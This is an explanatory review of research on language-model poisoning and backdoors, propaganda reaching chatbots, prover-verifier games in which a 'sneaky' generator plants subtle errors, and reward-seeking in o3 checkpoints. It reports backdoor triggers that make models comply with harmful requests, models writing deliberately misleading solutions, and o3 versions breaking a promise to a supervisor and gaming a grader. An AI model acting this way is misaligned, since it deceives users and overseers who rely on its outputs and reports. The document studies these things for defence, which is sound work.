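Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that one kind of poisoning attack on a language model can succeed with far fewer documents than a limit of 9% might suggest. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The attack aimed to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

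Researchers trained 72 models, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and measured how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

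The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, though further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. In the other, the trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold had little effect.

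This does not mean that 250 articles can make a chatbot assert a particular falsehood. Ordinary text contains little or no information about what should follow an artificial trigger, so almost nothing counteracts the poisoned documents. Many accurate articles contradict a false claim about a well-known politician. Fewer contradict an obscure claim in a data void, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could plant one. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe, helpful chatbot.

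The result is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit because the limit concerns a learner's average error over all its inputs, while the study measured what happens after a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the model fails every time, the backdoor adds only 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate. That is less than the unavoidable error of about 0.00016% that the limit allows for when 0.00016% of the examples are false. A very small share of false data can therefore control the answers to a few unusual inputs while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

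### Filtering, robust estimation and provenance

The simplest defence is to exclude known propaganda sites from training data and search results. GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claims, which was in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. A sample of 34 is too small to detect a small effect. The same claims may also have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list.

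Existing filters are also incomplete. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports a Reporters Without Borders finding that most chatbots still gave users access to Russian state outlets that are under EU sanctions. Propaganda can also reach chatbots through a trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources.

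Robust estimation limits the influence of any single item. In the example with 99 honest reports, the learner could use the median instead of the average. One false report, however extreme, would then move the estimate by at most half the gap between the middle report and the next one. This works only while honest reports are in the majority. In a data void, most of the articles may come from the propagandist, so a method that follows the majority would make the problem worse.

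Souly and colleagues point out that poisoning gives the defender one advantage: the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. They recommend more work on filtering data and detecting backdoors, but they did not test these defences.

Provenance, a record of where each claim came from, can help even when no reliable article exists. Claude's answer about Volnoye traced every report to the Russian Ministry of Defence, so the user could see that several reports all came from one source. Chatbots don't give such warnings consistently. In the Harvard study, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, but only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site's articles as one side of conflicting reports.

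Training makes provenance harder to preserve because a model can learn a phrase without keeping a record of its source. Princeton SPIA (2026) describes how phrases from Chinese state media move through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text. A chatbot that uses live search still has access to the page it retrieved, but may not use the information the same way each time. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, some answers presented its capture as fact, others attributed the claim to the Russian ministry with or without a warning, and others reported no evidence for it.

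## A language model trained to make wrong solutions look right

A worked solution to a mathematics problem, unlike a news report, contains everything a reader needs to check it. Checking is also usually easier than solving, so a weak predictor may be able to judge a much stronger generator. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks.

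The generator, called the prover, produces an argument that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, whether or not that is true. The predictor, called the verifier, uses the argument to estimate the probability that the answer is yes. The predictor's loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the generator's loss is −ln of the probability the predictor gives to yes. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

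The aim is a predictor that is complete, meaning some generator can always convince it of a true claim, and sound, meaning no generator can convince it of a false one.

### Why the predictor should commit first

Whether the game produces such a predictor depends on the order of play:

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The predictor sees the question before choosing its strategy | It can settle on the right answer to that question and ignore the argument |
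| The generator commits first, then the predictor, then the question appears | The generator makes its arguments uninformative |
| Both commit at once, then the question appears | A good equilibrium exists, but so does one in which the predictor ignores every argument |
| The predictor commits first, before the question appears | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |

A generator that commits first would make its arguments useless, because informative arguments would increase its average loss. Suppose that half of all answers are yes. If the arguments reveal nothing, the predictor does best to estimate a 50% chance of yes every time, and the generator's average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the arguments lead the predictor to estimate 80% half the time and 20% the other half, the average loss rises to 0.92. As in the signalling games, information cannot raise the predictor's average estimate,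 and the logarithm penalises a low estimate more than it rewards a high one. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of spreading so much material that people cannot tell what is true.

A predictor that commits first can choose a standard that true claims can meet and false ones can't. The generator then gains by giving good proofs of true claims. The theorem assumes that the predictor can apply such a standard.

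In one experiment, the predictor had to find a small plus sign of a particular colour in an image but could examine only part of it. The generator pointed it to a location. When there was no such plus, the generator chose the patch that looked most like one, and the predictor rejected it. The researchers then froze the predictor and trained the generator further, but the generator still could not get it to accept false claims. They also trained another predictor with a generator trained only to help it answer correctly. That predictor accepted every false claim when later paired with a generator that tried to mislead it, probably because its training had never required it to check.

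### One model with a helpful and a sneaky role

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. The generator wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and the predictor judged whether each solution was correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the predictor's initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power of the generator's.

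The same generator played two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the predictor. In the sneaky role, it earned them for convincing wrong solutions, and its instructions told it to "introduce a subtle flaw that changes the solution". Each round had three steps:

1. Train the predictor to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original generator and from every earlier round.
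2. Train the generator in both roles against that predictor.
3. Add the generator's new solutions to the predictor's training material for the next round.

Both models started each round from their original weights, and the predictor always received the same amount of training and the same number of solutions per problem. Any improvement therefore had to come from the choice of solutions.

A solution that scored below its group's average received a reward of −1. One that scored above the average received the difference as a reward if it suited the role, or as a penalty if it did not. The table shows the rewards four solutions would receive in each role.

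| Solution | Score relative to average | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | +1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion, or incorrectness ahead of persuasion in the sneaky role. It worked less well, they suspect because the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the predictor recognise the sneaky role without checking the mathematics. Under the reward in the table, a very small classifier could also tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did little better than guessing.

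The sneaky solutions became more subtle over time. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky solution set up the problem correctly but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did the arithmetic correctly, and got 75. A predictor that checked only the arithmetic would catch the first mistake but miss the second.

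### How well the predictor and human checkers did

The sneaky role took more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions as the rounds went on. Sharing weights with the helpful role might have slowed it down, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. One was rewarded for high scores, whether its solutions were right or wrong.

These attackers generally took longer to succeed against predictors from later rounds. When the predictor had a hundredth of the generator's computing power, they succeeded in round 0, before the predictor had trained on any sneaky solutions, but none succeeded within 8,000 steps in later rounds. When the predictor had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

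The predictor also became more accurate at choosing the best solution from a set that was half correct and half wrong, but this depended on its size. When the predictor had a ten-thousandth of the generator's computing power, training became unstable and the generator's solutions were poor. A predictor as large as the generator did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a generator of similar ability can more easily anticipate its mistakes.

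The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small model could check would be easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. For comparison, they trained another generator only to reach the correct answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. The answers were usually right, but the solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

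| Generator | Problems solved | Errors by human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | About 40% | Few |
| After training for correctness alone | 80% | Nearly twice as many |
| After training in the helpful role | 60% | About the same as before training |

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the 60% and 80% figures. The 40% figure follows from OpenAI's statement that the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. The helpful generator therefore improved without becoming harder to check, but it was considerably less accurate than a generator trained only for correctness.

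People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, so errors that were harder for the small model to detect also seem to have been harder for people. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

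Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining. They first trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller predictor could check them. A sneaky version of the translator wrote solutions supporting wrong answers. The regular translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a generator trained in the ordinary game.

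That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary generator could not work through the problem before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of the generator's low score. They also did not test whether people found the translator's solutions easier to check.

### Why a deceiver can make a predictor better

A predictor trained on ordinary mistakes may learn a shortcut. Suppose all correct solutions are tidy and nine in ten wrong ones are untidy. On an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions, a predictor that accepts anything tidy is right 95% of the time. A predictor that checks the arithmetic, accepts every correct solution and catches 80% of the wrong ones is right only 90% of the time, so training will favour judging by tidiness.

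Now suppose a sneaky generator writes tidy solutions with arithmetic errors, and these replace half of the wrong solutions in the training data. Checking for tidiness now catches only 45% of wrong solutions, so its accuracy falls to 72.5%. If checking the arithmetic still catches 80%, its accuracy stays at 90%, so training will favour the arithmetic check. The generator then has to find another kind of error, such as multiplying by the wrong number. Adversarial training on images works the same way.

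The experiment supports this explanation, since the predictor became harder to fool without any extra training. However, the later rounds also included better helpful solutions, so the sneaky ones may not explain all of the improvement. Kirchner and colleagues ran another version with no sneaky role, in which the generator was trained only to get high scores, and the predictor still became somewhat more robust. The improvement may depend on having wrong solutions that fool the predictor in the training data, whether or not the generator was told to produce them.

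The method also depends on knowing the answers. If the predictor accepts a wrong solution and nobody knows the true answer, that solution may enter the next round's training data labeled "correct" and make the predictor worse. School mathematics problems have known answers, but many of the questions for which people most want a reliable checker do not.

The sneaky generator was no more capable than the helpful one, since they were the same model. The researchers chose this setup because they wanted to know whether people could trust solutions from models of a given kind. A predictor that withstands one model may still fail against a stronger one. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 paper on a similar arrangement, warns that a language model may miss flawed arguments when a subject is near the limit of its competence. The paper's best results were in chemistry and physics, where the predictor knew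 enough to keep challenging the generator.

Even an untrained predictor can resist some deception. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could challenge it over several rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, an increase that could be due to chance. Sonnet was only following instructions, however, and training it against Haiku, as Kirchner and colleagues trained their generator, might have revealed weaknesses in Haiku that these two strategies missed.

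### Training checkers against deliberate errors

Later researchers trained models to judge individual steps instead of whole solutions, which makes it easier to locate a mistake. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a generator that changes one correct step into a wrong one. To confirm that a change was harmful, they had another model finish the solution several times from each version of the step. They kept a pair of steps only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.

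Over two rounds, the predictor's accuracy on steps that people had labelled rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on one test, ProcessBench. The starting predictor had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may have come from that training in general rather than from the opponent. Results on two other tests show a further complication:

| Test | Errors caught, before | Errors caught, after | Correct steps accepted, before | Correct steps accepted, after |
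|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74.2% | 76.9% | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench | 64.0% | 52.8% | 45.9% | 68.2% |

Average accuracy rose on both tests. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, it rose only because the predictor rejected fewer correct steps, and the predictor caught fewer errors than before. This could make the predictor less useful to someone who mainly wants protection against a deceiver.

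The results also depended on how strong a predictor the generator faced. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new predictor only 13.2% of the time, and training on data from that contest lowered the predictor's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues also matched the new generator against the original predictor, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on data from both contests produced the final accuracy of 77.7%.

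*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) provides a better test of whether the generator helps, because it compares a predictor trained against a generator with others trained on fixed collections of errors. The generator received a reward of 1 for a wrong step that fooled the predictor, 0 for a wrong step that the predictor caught and −1 for a step that was still correct. The researchers then used each predictor to guide four language models through mathematics problems.

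They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest predictor trained on fixed errors, but their individual scores imply a gain of only about 2.3. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, none of the four models showed a gain. On JEEBench, a harder set from Indian engineering entrance exams, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 4.7 points. Training against a deceiver therefore seems to have helped mainly with unfamiliar problems. Although trained only on mathematics, the predictor noticed a missing conversion from centimetres to metres in a solution to one chemistry problem.

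The same predictor often missed solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced errors of this kind. If so, this is an example of a predictor learning to detect only the kinds of errors its generator produces. They also found that a larger generator helped more than a larger predictor, which is consistent with this explanation.

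A predictor can also be usefully trained alongside a model that tries to solve problems correctly. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025), the predictor learned to detect such a model's errors, and the model earned rewards for sound steps as well as correct answers. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, two small models trained this way scored 7.3 and 10.0 points higher than with strong reinforcement-learning methods. These scores measure how well the models solved problems, not whether the predictor could have resisted a deliberate deceiver.

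### Misleading that nobody ordered

During reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to satisfy its grader without being told to deceive. If the grader checks only whether a program passes certain tests, a model can get as much reward by working out what those tests require as by doing what the user wanted. The two approaches look the same until what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants.

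In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts to test versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI leaders who preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If a model follows the grader, its first copy will use single quotation marks and its second will use double ones.

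Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

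| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version usually broke its promise when the grader rewarded this, even though its developers supposedly wanted honesty. It had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, which suggests that it already acted as if finishing the task was what mattered. The difference was also much larger in the late version in a second test, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

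Højmark and colleagues checked this measurement on three models they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leaders, respectively. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. A constant bias like this would not explain why the difference grew during o3's training. The tested versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not show how often the released model behaved this way.

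*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a simpler case. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray note beside the request indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

A model's tendency to please its grader may be hard to remove by further training. A model that keeps its promises only because the grader is likely to check them earns the same reward as one that would keep them anyway. Penalising broken promises may therefore teach the model only to predict when the grader is likely to check.
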